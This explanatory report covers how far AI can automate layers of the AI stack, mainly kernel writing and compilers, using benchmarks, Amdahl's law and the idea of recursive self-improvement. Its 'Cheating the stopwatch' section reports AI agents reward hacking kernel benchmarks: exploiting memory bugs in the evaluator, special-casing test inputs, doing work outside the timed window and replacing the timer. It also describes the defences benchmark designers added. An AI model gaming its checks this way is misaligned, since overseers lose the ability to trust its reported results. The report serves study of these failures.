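# Which layers of the AI stack are most exposed to automation by AI itself

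## What are the layers of the AI stack, and what makes one easy for AI to improve?

The AI stack is the set of technologies used to train and run an artificial intelligence model. It ranges from small programs that do arithmetic on a chip to the design of the model itself. People used to write and tune nearly all of it by hand, but AI systems now do part of that work. For example, Chen, Wang and Qu note in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) that AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, discovers algorithms that are then used in the infrastructure for developing AI.

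AI has got much further at improving some layers of the stack than others, and improvements to some layers matter more. A tenfold improvement to a part that takes up little time or money changes almost nothing, while a modest improvement to another part can make every later model cheaper to train. Two questions therefore need separate answers: how readily AI can improve a layer (its exposure), and how much improving that layer speeds up AI progress as a whole (its leverage).

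The stack has no official division. A workable one has seven layers: kernels, compilers, inference serving, data pipelines, agent harnesses, training recipes and architecture.

### One request and one training run

When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, the request first reaches the agent harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn a model into an agent. The harness puts the relevant files into the prompt, sends it to the model, runs any command the model generates and returns the output, often dozens of times for a single request. Product engineers at AI companies write harnesses, and so do many outside developers, because changing a harness doesn't require access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

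Every call from the harness goes to the inference serving layer, the software that runs a trained model for many users at once. It groups requests into batches so that the chips do more useful work per pass, manages the memory for each unfinished answer, and spreads the load over many machines. Infrastructure engineers at AI and cloud companies build it, along with contributors to open-source serving projects.

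The model's architecture is the structure of the computation the servers run. Current frontier models are Transformers, whose attention layers relate each piece of a text to the others. Research scientists chose the architecture long before this request arrived.

A compiler translates the program describing the computation into instructions for a particular chip and optimizes it, for example by merging several steps into one. Compiler engineers work mostly at chipmakers and the larger AI companies. The bottom layer consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU (the type of processor that runs most AI) or another AI chip. Compilers generate many kernels automatically, but performance engineers still tune the busiest ones individually, because a handful of operations take up most of the chip's time.

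A company that uses several kinds of chip has to repeat much of this lower-level work for each one. In an investor video transcribed by Willison (2026), Tom Brown, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that each chip needs its own software and inference stack, and that Anthropic runs its Claude models on four chip families.

The training run behind the model began months earlier with the data pipeline, the steps that collect, filter, mix and generate training material. That material includes reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically scored practice tasks where a model learns by trial and error. Data engineers and researchers run the pipeline, and outside experts help write and check tasks. The training recipe determines how the model learns from the material. It includes the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights), the schedules, settings and objectives,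 and the order of the stages. Research scientists and research engineers develop it, usually through many small experiments.

From there the training run uses the same architecture, compilers and many of the same kinds of kernel as the programmer's request, but it runs for weeks on thousands of chips. Reinforcement learning also uses inference software, because the model has to produce answers before they can be scored. A gain in one layer can therefore improve both training and serving.

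### Propose, score, select

Nearly all attempts to have AI improve these layers use the same loop. A model proposes a change, such as a rewritten kernel or a different learning schedule. An automatic test, called the evaluator, tries the change and gives it a numerical score. The system keeps the best versions, and the model modifies those, usually after seeing the scores and error messages.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, call the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes the "improver". In a slightly simplified form, they write one round as

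X′ = I(X; Φ)

where X is the thing under improvement, Φ the feedback, I the improver and X′ the changed version. In most systems X changes every round and I stays as its designers left it.

Anthropic puts each new Claude model through a small version of this loop, described in *When AI builds itself*. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

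Humans fixed the goal and the measure of success in advance there, which matters a good deal. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI and concluded that the evaluator limits every branch of the field. They rank evaluators from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work, and observe that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with higher-ranked evaluators. Their sample leans heavily toward 2026 papers and misses whatever the leading companies do not publish. Still, the pattern makes sense because the self-improvement loop optimizes whatever the evaluator rewards, and a vague evaluator gives it little guidance.

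### Five tests of exposure

A layer's exposure is how easily AI can find, test and deploy improvements to it with little human work. This depends on roughly five things.

The most basic factor is whether a machine can compute the score. This is easy for a kernel, since a program can compare its output with that of a slow but trusted version and time both. It is much harder for a dataset, because the usual way to learn whether data is good is to train a model on it. In Owen's (2024) interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, debugging came out as one of the easier tasks to automate, partly because a fix is easy to verify, and interpreting experimental results came out as one of the harder ones.

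A layer is also easier for AI to improve when each trial is quick and cheap, because the loop may need hundreds or thousands of trials. A kernel test can take seconds on one chip, whereas a thousand four-week training runs, one after another, would take about 77 years. Researchers get around this by working at proxy scale, which means testing an idea on a small, cheap model or run before trying it at full size.

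Cheap trials help only if the score predicts the gain in real use, and a score measured at proxy scale may not. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

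A score can also mislead through reward hacking, where a system scores well on the evaluator without achieving what its designers wanted to measure. A kernel that returns a stored answer instead of computing one would be a simple example. The risk is greatest where the evaluator is itself a model. Chen and colleagues describe systems that reward their own outputs and end up exploiting their own judges.

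The amount of room left for improvement also matters. Anthropic warns that its 52-fold figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code had, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speedup. The comparison between models, and with the human on the same task, is more informative. Kernels have a known ceiling, the roofline, which is the highest speed a chip's arithmetic and memory bandwidth allow for a given operation. A kernel that already runs at 80% of its roofline can become at most 1.25 times as fast, unless someone changes the operation itself. Training recipes and architectures have no comparable known ceiling, so the room for improvement there could be large or small.

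Finally, some changes are much easier than others to deploy and undo. An engineer can swap a kernel or a prompt and restore the old one the same day. A new architecture usually has to wait for the next model, and if it performs poorly at full size, the company has lost a training run. People can slow down even small changes. As AI began to write more of Anthropic's code, the company found that human code review had become a new bottleneck.

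How easily AI can improve a layer can change over time. In 2024, Owen found no clear view on whether AI could automate performance engineering, which means making an established system run faster or use less memory. By mid-2026, Anthropic was calling Claude superhuman at the company's speedup test, which covers only a narrow part of that work.

### Epoch AI's scale for how much of the work AI does

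The phrase "with little human work" needs its own measure. The research institute Epoch AI proposed one in June 2026 in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. Economists use the O\*NET database to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its entries for computer scientists are far too broad to show what AI can do in a research lab, so Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho wrote a more detailed list of tasks for AI research alone.

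Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks in six categories: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run", for instance, covers monitoring training runs for problems, maintaining large hardware clusters, and keeping the serving of models to the public stable. Each task is rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The right-hand column below applies the scale to an invented job, speeding up a slow kernel.

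| Rating | AI's part in the task | Speeding up a slow kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. AI adds nothing. | The engineer works alone. |
| 1 | Marginal. AI is handy for lookups or brainstorming, but the work and who does it stay the same. | The engineer asks a chatbot what a setting does. |
| 2 | Assists. AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a human mostly drives and reviews everything. | AI drafts a section, which the engineer checks and reworks. |
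| 3 | Collaborates. AI does large chunks under close direction; a human makes the decisions and joins the pieces. | AI writes whole versions to the engineer's plan. |
| 4 | Leads. AI completes most of the task from a broad request; a human supervises, corrects and approves. | The engineer asks for a faster kernel and approves the result. |
| 5 | Autonomous. AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. | AI finds the slow kernel, replaces it and moves on. |

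The step from 3 to 4 probably matters most, because the human stops assembling the work and starts supervising it. Anthropic has since adopted the scale for an index of its own research, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task wherever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They considered arranging the tasks by the usual stages of model development (pre-training, post-training and inference) but decided against it. Many tasks, such as writing code for experiments, would appear under every stage, and others would fit none of them, since real training is far more tangled than a simple sequence. They add that a list by stage might still be workable.

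The first of those objections also applies to the seven layers, since people write experiment code in all of them. But a layer is a part of the stack that can be improved, and tasks are the work of improving it, so AI could lead the coding in every layer while humans still decide what to try in each.

Denain, Kwon and Ho call the ratings quite subjective, and their post appeared in a newsletter that Epoch AI sets aside for more opinionated or informal pieces. A deeper problem, they concede, is that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and a list of human tasks would miss that progress.

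### Leverage

Leverage is how much an improvement in a layer speeds up AI progress as a whole. The starting point for estimating it is Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps the whole only in proportion to that part's share of the time:

whole speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the part takes, and s is how many times faster the part becomes.

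Two hypothetical layers, a shuffler and a curriculum, can serve as examples. The shuffler moves data between chips and takes up 5% of the time of every training run (p = 0.05). A machine can test a new version in two seconds, so an AI system tries thousands overnight and makes the shuffler ten times as fast (s = 10). Engineers install it the next morning. The whole run becomes 1 / (0.95 + 0.005) ≈ 1.047 times as fast. Even if the shuffler took no time at all, the run would be only 1.053 times as fast.

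The curriculum determines what the model learns first. Each trustworthy trial takes a month, small models produce misleading results, and researchers argue over every result. After a year of these trials, AI has contributed one change, which lets a model reach the same quality with 30% less computing, so the same chips can do the work of 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as many. The curriculum therefore has very low exposure but high leverage, while the shuffler has very high exposure and hardly any leverage.

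Researchers often express gains like the curriculum's as effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In the video that Willison transcribed, Brown describes a model that needs 100 units of compute. After a fourfold gain in efficiency, 25 units will train the same model, or the full 100 will train one that would previously have needed 400. Brown also told investors that such multipliers stack. Some surely do, but if two methods remove the same waste, their combined gain will be less than the product of their separate gains.

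Amdahl's law applies to research organizations as well as to chips, and Anthropic uses it to explain its own code-review bottleneck. But the law assumes that the mix of work stays the same. When a step takes almost no effort, people tend to do far more of it, and a team that can suddenly run a hundred times as many experiments may change how it divides its work. The formula therefore gives a good first estimate of leverage for a kernel, but a weaker one for a whole research programme.

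### When improvement becomes recursive

The faster shuffler is an improvement in something AI uses. For recursive self-improvement, the improved system must also be better at making the next improvement. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the modern sense to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who used the term only for growth in a system's ability to improve, not in its performance on tasks.

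*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a usable test for this, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next one. If so, the improver, which Liu and colleagues denote I, is itself one of the things that change. This does not require any single program to rewrite itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the loop can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together. It adds that a change to one component need not improve the system's general research ability.

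Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says nobody has built one yet. The broader sense is more useful for comparing layers, because the narrow one doesn't distinguish between the seven.

Improving a layer can help AI make further improvements, but how it does so depends on the layer. A faster kernel frees some computing time for more attempts at writing kernels, though it doesn't make the model better at writing them. A better training recipe can produce a more capable successor, which may then propose better recipes, but only after a new training run. A better harness can immediately change the agent making the improvements, if that agent runs inside the harness. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe this feedback as a loop in which AI systems produce software improvements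 that lead to more capable AI systems, which produce further improvements. They expect at least some acceleration, but add that limits on compute and the difficulty of fitting new tools into real work could dampen it.

A loop can produce a steadily better kernel over a thousand rounds without improving the model that writes it, so repetition alone is little evidence of self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu et al., 2026) compares the evidence across methods and finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but it finds no proof yet of self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

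## How well does AI write the kernels that run on the chips?

A kernel engineer takes an operation that already gives the right answer and makes a particular chip do it faster. Much of this work is managing how data moves. A GPU has a large main memory that is slow compared with its arithmetic units, and a small, fast memory beside those units. A naive program for multiplying two big matrices fetches the same numbers from main memory over and over. An engineer cuts the matrices into tiles that fit in the fast memory and uses each tile as often as possible before replacing it. The best tile size depends on the chip, the number format and the shapes of the matrices, so finding it takes a lot of trial and error.

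Another common technique is fusing kernels. Suppose a model multiplies two matrices and then adds a third to the result. With two separate kernels, the first writes the product to main memory and the second reads it back. A single fused kernel avoids that write and read by doing the addition while the product is still in fast memory. Engineers also write kernels that load the next tile while the chip works on the current one.

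An engineer can work out the roofline for an operation in advance. The operation needs at least as long as its arithmetic takes at the chip's peak rate, and at least as long as its data takes to travel at full memory bandwidth. A chip can do both at once, so the minimum time is the larger of the two:

minimum time = max(arithmetic operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

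*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to a widely used set of kernel-writing problems, gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the roughly 96 MB of data needs at least 0.029 milliseconds. Arithmetic is therefore the limit, and a kernel that took 0.276 milliseconds would be at 50% of the roofline. For simpler operations, such as adding two matrices, memory is usually the limit. Real kernels fall somewhat short of the roofline because the calculation assumes perfect use of the chip. A measured time below the minimum means there is an error in the kernel, the test or the calculation.

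### AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication kernel

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) uses an evolutionary version of the propose-and-score loop. It keeps a database of programs and their scores. At each step it assembles a prompt, and two Gemini models respond with new programs. Gemini Flash, the faster model, supplies a wide range of ideas, and Gemini Pro, the stronger one, supplies more considered suggestions. Automatic evaluators run each program, check its answers and score it. The results go into the database, where an evolutionary algorithm chooses which programs appear in later prompts.

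Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the multiplication into smaller pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google DeepMind says this kind of optimization would have taken experts weeks, while the automated experiments took days. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a standard attention kernel, by up to 32.5%, even though a compiler had already optimized the code.

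The two matrix multiplication figures are enough to work out how much of the training time this kernel took. By Amdahl's law, making a part s times as fast saves this fraction of the total time:

time saved = p × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the bracket is 0.187. The saving was 0.01, so the kernel's share of training time was p = 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 0.053, or roughly 5%, about the same as the hypothetical shuffler's. (If "23% faster" means that the kernel took 23% less time, p is about 4.3%.) A 1% saving is still worth having on a run as large as Gemini's, but it's much smaller than the 23% in the headline.

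### Kernels in production at Meta

Meta has reported a much larger gain on a whole model. Its *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that searches a tree of candidate versions of each kernel. The agent picks a promising candidate, has a language model change it, measures the result and decides whether to continue from there or back up. It uses evolutionary methods and Monte Carlo tree search, which balances following up good candidates against trying neglected ones. A new candidate may build on its parent, borrow from its siblings or start from scratch when the search gets stuck. The model receives each kernel's running time, along with profiler output that shows whether memory or arithmetic is slowing the kernel down.

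On Andromeda, one of Meta's advertising models, the new kernels raised inference throughput on NVIDIA GPUs by more than 60%. The baseline already used highly optimized kernels, including those from NVIDIA's own libraries and those generated by the compiler in PyTorch, the framework in which researchers write most models. On Meta's own MTIA chips, training throughput for another advertising model rose by over 25%. The work took hours instead of the weeks experts had needed.

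Amdahl's law implies that Andromeda is very different from Gemini. A 60% rise in throughput means that each request takes 1 / 1.6 = 62.5% of the time it did, so the operations that KernelEvolve improved must have taken at least 37.5% of the original time. Advertising models have many unusual operations that nobody had tuned individually. Meta's technical paper, *KernelEvolve* (2025), counts more than 200 kinds of data preparation step alone, and says that hand-tuning one kernel for one type of chip takes two to eight weeks of expert work. A new chip generation arrives every 12 to 18 months, and much of the tuning has to start again.

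For some of these operations, having a kernel at all matters more than having a fast one. If a data preparation step has no MTIA kernel, Meta has to run it on separate CPU servers, and the extra network trip takes 10 to 20 milliseconds out of a total budget of under 100. Even a kernel that performs far below the roofline can avoid that delay.

KernelEvolve writes kernels for NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs, MTIA chips and CPUs. No public language model has been trained on MTIA code, so the system adds the relevant parts of Meta's internal manuals to the prompt. Without such help, a system that writes good kernels for one chip may do worse on another. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 110 operations on six hardware platforms. One specialized agent, AutoKernel, wrote correct kernels for 87% of them on NVIDIA hardware and 25% on chips from Iluvatar CoreX. Successful kernels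 were still cheap to produce. Specialized agents used about five million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each one, or around $7 at the study's average price.

### A contest and a leaderboard

A contest for AI-generated kernels at the MLSys 2026 conference drew 245 submissions. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that their University of Washington team won one category and placed second and third in two others without a human writing or editing any kernel code. The agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, first wrote a correct version in Triton, a relatively simple language for kernels. They then translated it into CUDA, NVIDIA's lower-level language, profiled it and fixed whatever was slowing it down.

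The winning entry, for a type of linear attention, came from the fully autonomous mode. In the agent-assisted mode, people gave directions but never opened the code. Their directions were usually one sentence, such as a suggestion to use the chip's matrix units. Because agents wrote the kernels in both modes, the rankings compare ways of using agents and don't show how the kernels would have compared with an expert's.

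The largest public test is harder to dismiss. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 235 problems from 124 real AI models, all for NVIDIA's B200 GPU. "SOL" stands for speed of light, NVIDIA's name for the roofline limit. The score for a kernel is

score = (T_baseline − T_limit) / ((T_kernel − T_limit) + (T_baseline − T_limit))

where each T is a running time. A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one at the hardware limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the limit is 1, then a kernel that takes 2.5 milliseconds is four times as fast as the baseline and scores 0.86, although it has reached only 40% of the roofline.

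On November 11, 2026, a system from Amazon ranked first on all three public leaderboards it had entered. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's kernels were 4.40 times as fast as the baseline across 209 problems, using a geometric mean to keep a few enormous speedups from dominating. On the 33 problems with low-precision numbers, they were 9.19 times as fast. The system produced a kernel that the official site accepted as correct for every problem in the benchmark.

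CompoundingKernel keeps an archive of every correct kernel found so far for each problem. A language model acting as controller reads the archive, picks a kernel to start from and gives an agent one direction to try. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, with over a thousand sessions at once. Slow kernels stay in the archive because they sometimes lead to faster ones. On one problem, when the best kernel ran at 9.71 times the baseline speed, the controller's next direction was a complete rewrite of the attention step, which ran at only 1.52 times. Two attempts later, another agent had combined the rewrite with a different kernel and reached 13.97 times, and kernels descended from that one eventually reached 27.36 times.

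The main constraint seems to have been how quickly agents could test kernels. Early in the run, agents were queuing for GPUs that were busy only about 13% of the time, because each agent reserved a GPU while its code was still compiling on a CPU. After the team moved compilation out of the reserved time and made several smaller fixes, the same GPUs tested 3.6 times as many kernels an hour. A comparison of search methods also suggests that testing speed was the limit. In equal time, the language-model controller beat a conventional tree search on 35 of 38 problems, but it had made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. With equal numbers of attempts, it did better on only 15. This evidence is strong but indirect, because Qu and colleagues have not tested the limit by varying the number of agents.

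People still approved fixes to the harness, chose which kernels to submit, and moved computing power towards problems where the system was just behind first place. That division of work would be about a 4 ("Leads") on Epoch AI's scale.

Agents might benefit from better ideas as well as more measurements. Qu and colleagues found no gain from making agents read general reference material. But Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *D2K-BENCH*, gave agents an expert's design for the specific kernel, without the code. One hint was to update a small square matrix repeatedly and touch the large rectangular one only at the end. With such hints, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote kernels that ran about 1.5 times as fast as those they wrote unaided. So even strong models were missing design ideas that experts already had.

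### Harder comparisons

Other tests from 2026 produced far less impressive results. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the original KernelBench, which tests whether models can write faster versions of 250 PyTorch programs. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an average speedup of 1.43 under the usual rules. Zhang and colleagues then switched on a standard PyTorch setting that sends matrix multiplications to the GPU's specialized matrix units, as most practitioners would, and added hidden tests with different inputs. The speedup fell to 0.88, so the kernels were on average slower than ordinary PyTorch. With these changes, none of the seven models averaged above 1 at any difficulty level.

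The models in that test could not run their code and improve it. They gave five separate answers to each problem and were scored on the fastest correct one. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a model can find in a long search.

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Atrex-Bench, a benchmark of 30 operations in 440 sizes, taken from records of what Alibaba runs on clusters with over 10,000 chips. The score is the fraction of the roofline that the kernels reach, weighted by each operation's share of GPU time. One attention operation makes up 36% of the weight, and the top five make up about 64%. Of six frontier coding agents, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 10.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 5.9%.

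The agents did much better on operations limited by memory. Claude Opus 4.7 typically reached 21% of the roofline on those, but only 0.9% on operations limited by arithmetic. Keeping the matrix units busy takes careful tile scheduling, which the most heavily used operations tend to need.

### How a fourfold gain and a 10% score can both be true

A speedup and a roofline score have different denominators. The link between them is simple:

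fraction of roofline = speedup × the baseline's own fraction of roofline

On the two largest boards of SOL-ExecBench, a perfect kernel would be about ten times as fast as the baseline, so CompoundingKernel's fourfold speedup reaches around 40% of the hardware limit. On the low-precision board, a perfect kernel would be about 38 times as fast, so a 9.19-fold speedup reaches only about 24%. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over plain PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still ran at less than a tenth of the hardware limit.

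That leaves a gap between about 40% and about 10%, which comes from differences in the operations, the models and the effort.

| Test | Compared with | Operations | Who wrote the kernels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | PyTorch code that an AI agent had already optimized | 209 problems from real models, all counted equally | Claude Opus 5.5, in a long search with many agents | 4.40 times as fast |
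| Zhang and colleagues | PyTorch with its fast matrix setting on | 247 standard problems, all counted equally | GPT-5.5, best of five single answers | 0.88 times as fast |
| Zang and colleagues | cuBLAS, NVIDIA's hand-tuned matrix library | 50 library routines | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, up to 30 minutes each | 0.51 times as fast |
| Yang and colleagues | The roofline | 30 production operations, weighted by GPU time | GPT-5.5, with a simple prompt and an unfamiliar language | 10.7% of the roofline |

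Yang and colleagues required FlyDSL, a language almost absent from the models' training data, to see whether agents could learn it from examples. They also ran the tests on a non-NVIDIA chip. Both choices make the task harder than writing CUDA for a B200, and the models were older than the one in CompoundingKernel.

Low roofline scores also look worse than they are, because Alibaba's production kernels are often far from the roofline too. On the typical operation, Claude Opus 4.7's kernels ran at 0.99 times the speed of the production version, and GPT-5.5's ran at 0.85 times. Some operations are so small that startup overhead takes up most of their running time. For one such attention operation, Yang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a profiler-guided search and a library of reference kernels. The resulting kernel reached only 0.42% of the roofline but ran 1.27 times as fast as the hand-tuned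 production kernel.

The same search beat the production kernel on all three operations tested, with both models. On a larger attention operation, it raised Claude Opus 4.7's result from 28% of the roofline to 42%, compared with about 36% for the production kernel. Three operations at one size each is a small sample, but the results suggest that the simple set-up caused much of the low score in the main test, and that a good search can beat production code even in a language largely unfamiliar to the model.

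### How much of a model's running time is within reach

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) estimates how much of a model's running time better kernels could save. The paper profiles seven workloads on A100 GPUs and sorts every kernel by type. It treats matrix multiplications, convolutions and FlashAttention from the standard libraries as already optimal, and the rest, apart from overhead such as copying, as "addressable". It then calculates the saving for each addressable operation using Amdahl's law and adds the savings up to estimate the total gain.

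| Workload | Addressable share of running time | Projected time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion parameters, inference | 8.9% | 1.32% |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, training | 16.1% | 2.39% |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, inference | 16.8% | 2.49% |
| Recommendation model, training | 41.9% | 6.21% |
| Recommendation model, inference | 58.2% | 8.63% |

The low figures for language models may still be too high. Every projection in the table assumes that AI saves about 14.8% of the addressable time, which matches GPT-5.6's results on 12 recommendation problems, where it won five with a median speedup of 1.55. On general problems, it won 22 of 56 with a median speedup of 1.235. Those rates would reduce the saving for the largest model to about 0.7%.

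The high addressable share for recommendation models also fits Meta's experience with Andromeda. Meta gained much more than 8.63%, but from a long search on a model full of unusual operations, whereas Agarwal and colleagues assumed modest gains on fewer than half of the kernels.

The study's weak point is its assumption that library kernels are already optimal. AlphaEvolve's gain for Gemini and the attention results on Alibaba's chips both came from the kind of operation that Agarwal and colleagues exclude. In the study's 70-billion-parameter model, four matrix multiplication kernels took 82.8% of the time. Making those four 5% faster would save 3.9% of the total, three times the projected saving from everything else.

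It is doubtful so far that AI can do that on NVIDIA's most established chips. The agents in Zang and colleagues' test reached only about half the speed of cuBLAS. Plain matrix multiplications were also among CompoundingKernel's weakest results, and on one SOL-ExecBench problem, L1-030, its kernel was slightly slower than the baseline. In a case study of the same problem in *KernelArc* (2026), another multi-agent system left the multiplication to NVIDIA's library, tuned the library's settings and fused in the addition that followed. The large gains have come mostly on new chips, unusual operations and low-precision formats, where people had done less tuning.

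### Cheating the stopwatch

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that wrote and optimized CUDA kernels by itself. According to *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), the agent rewrote a PyTorch program in a simpler form, translated that into a working kernel, improved the kernel by evolutionary search, and reused its best kernels as examples for new tasks. It matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and a reported speedup of over 50 times for some operations.

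Outside readers could not reproduce the speedups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they had got around the test. Within days, the company admitted that its system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", according to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The exploit let kernels skip the correctness check in a number of cases.

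The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later listed a trick that shows how such an exploit can work. The test runs the original program first, which leaves the right answer in memory. A kernel that does nothing may then be given the same memory for its output, so the test finds the right answer there and records a very short runtime. Sakana later built a stricter test. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) describes it and gives examples of kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

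Newer models still do this. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had written a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, that checked for the size of the test input and returned the numbers unchanged. It passed because all the test inputs were positive, and it got a speedup of 374. Agarwal and colleagues found that a block of zeros would pass four of the first 60 KernelBench problems, because the correct answers were smaller than the permitted error. One of their own kernels had scored a speedup of 283 while writing only 0.3% of its output. They looked into it only because that speed was above the roofline limit for a kernel limited by memory. Another bad kernel scored a believable 1.74, and for two days they thought it was their best result.

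Designers of later benchmarks have added many defences against reward hacking. When Lin and colleagues ran their own optimizing agent on SOL-ExecBench, they flagged 14.5% of its submissions for reward hacking. Some kernels did their work outside the timed period, some reused an answer saved from an earlier run, and some replaced the timer itself. The benchmark now gives each run fresh copies of the input at new memory addresses, clears the chip's cache, checks that the timing functions are intact, and has a language model read the code. Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests rescale the inputs and flip their signs. Zang and colleagues run each program twice, the second time with its kernel blanked out, and conclude that the kernel was not doing the work if the output stays the same.

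Some of the hacks are closer to bending the rules than to faking an answer. During roughly the first third of CompoundingKernel's search on one problem, the kernels that led to the winning one timed several variants of themselves on first use and kept the fastest. The team later banned this, which reduced the speed by about 6%, but the search soon made up the loss. On another problem, the fastest kernel passed every official test but failed when the team tried extreme inputs. They dropped it, even though this cut the speed from 1.62 times the baseline to about 0.48 times.

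Reading the code is a weak safeguard because the median CompoundingKernel program is about 7,000 lines long and agents write these programs faster than anyone can check them. A mathematical proof that the code is correct would make reading it unnecessary, but the verification tools that Qu and colleagues examined cannot yet model the B200's newest matrix instructions.

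## Can AI improve the compilers?

A better compiler can speed up every program built with it, while a better kernel speeds up one operation. But a faulty compiler can break all of those programs, so compiler work needs much stricter checks than kernel work.

A compiler first translates a program into an intermediate representation, or IR, a language between the one people write and the instructions a chip runs. It then makes a series of passes over the IR, each meant to make one kind of improvement, and turns the result into chip instructions. LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler framework, works like this. XLA, which Google uses to compile its AI models, goes through several IRs in turn, each with more detail about the hardware.

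*Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what a pass does. A program shifts the binary digits of the number 4 to the right by x places and keeps only the last digit. Since 4 is 100 in binary, the last digit is 1 only when x is 2, so the compiler can replace both steps with the test "x = 2". The answer is the same, but the change saves time only if nothing else in the program needs the shifted number. Otherwise the chip still has to do the shift, and the program gets slightly slower.

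Much of a compiler's work is choosing among several correct versions of a program, and the hard part is predicting which will be fastest. Inlining, for instance, replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body. This avoids the overhead of the call and often allows further simplifications, but too much of it makes the program larger, which can slow it down. Register allocation determines which values stay in registers, the chip's few fastest storage slots, and which go to memory. The order of the compiler's passes matters too, because one pass can create or destroy opportunities for another. Finding the best inlining is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every program. Compilers therefore rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that engineers have refined over decades.

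AI can edit the compiled code of one program, write better compiler heuristics for all programs, or do a compiler engineer's job of adding new optimizations and even writing whole compilers.

### Editing one program's compiled code

AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention by up to 32.5% by editing code that the XLA compiler had already optimized. Engineers had written the attention kernel by hand, and AlphaEvolve directly changed XLA's intermediate representation of it. According to Google DeepMind, engineers don't usually modify code at this level. AlphaEvolve also found a 15% speedup in the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs. The evaluator compared each edited version with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

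However, such an edit applies to only one configuration of one model. If engineers change the model and recompile it, they get fresh IR without the edit, unless someone has built the idea into the compiler. Google DeepMind had already put AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication kernel to use, but described the savings from this kind of edit as still to come.

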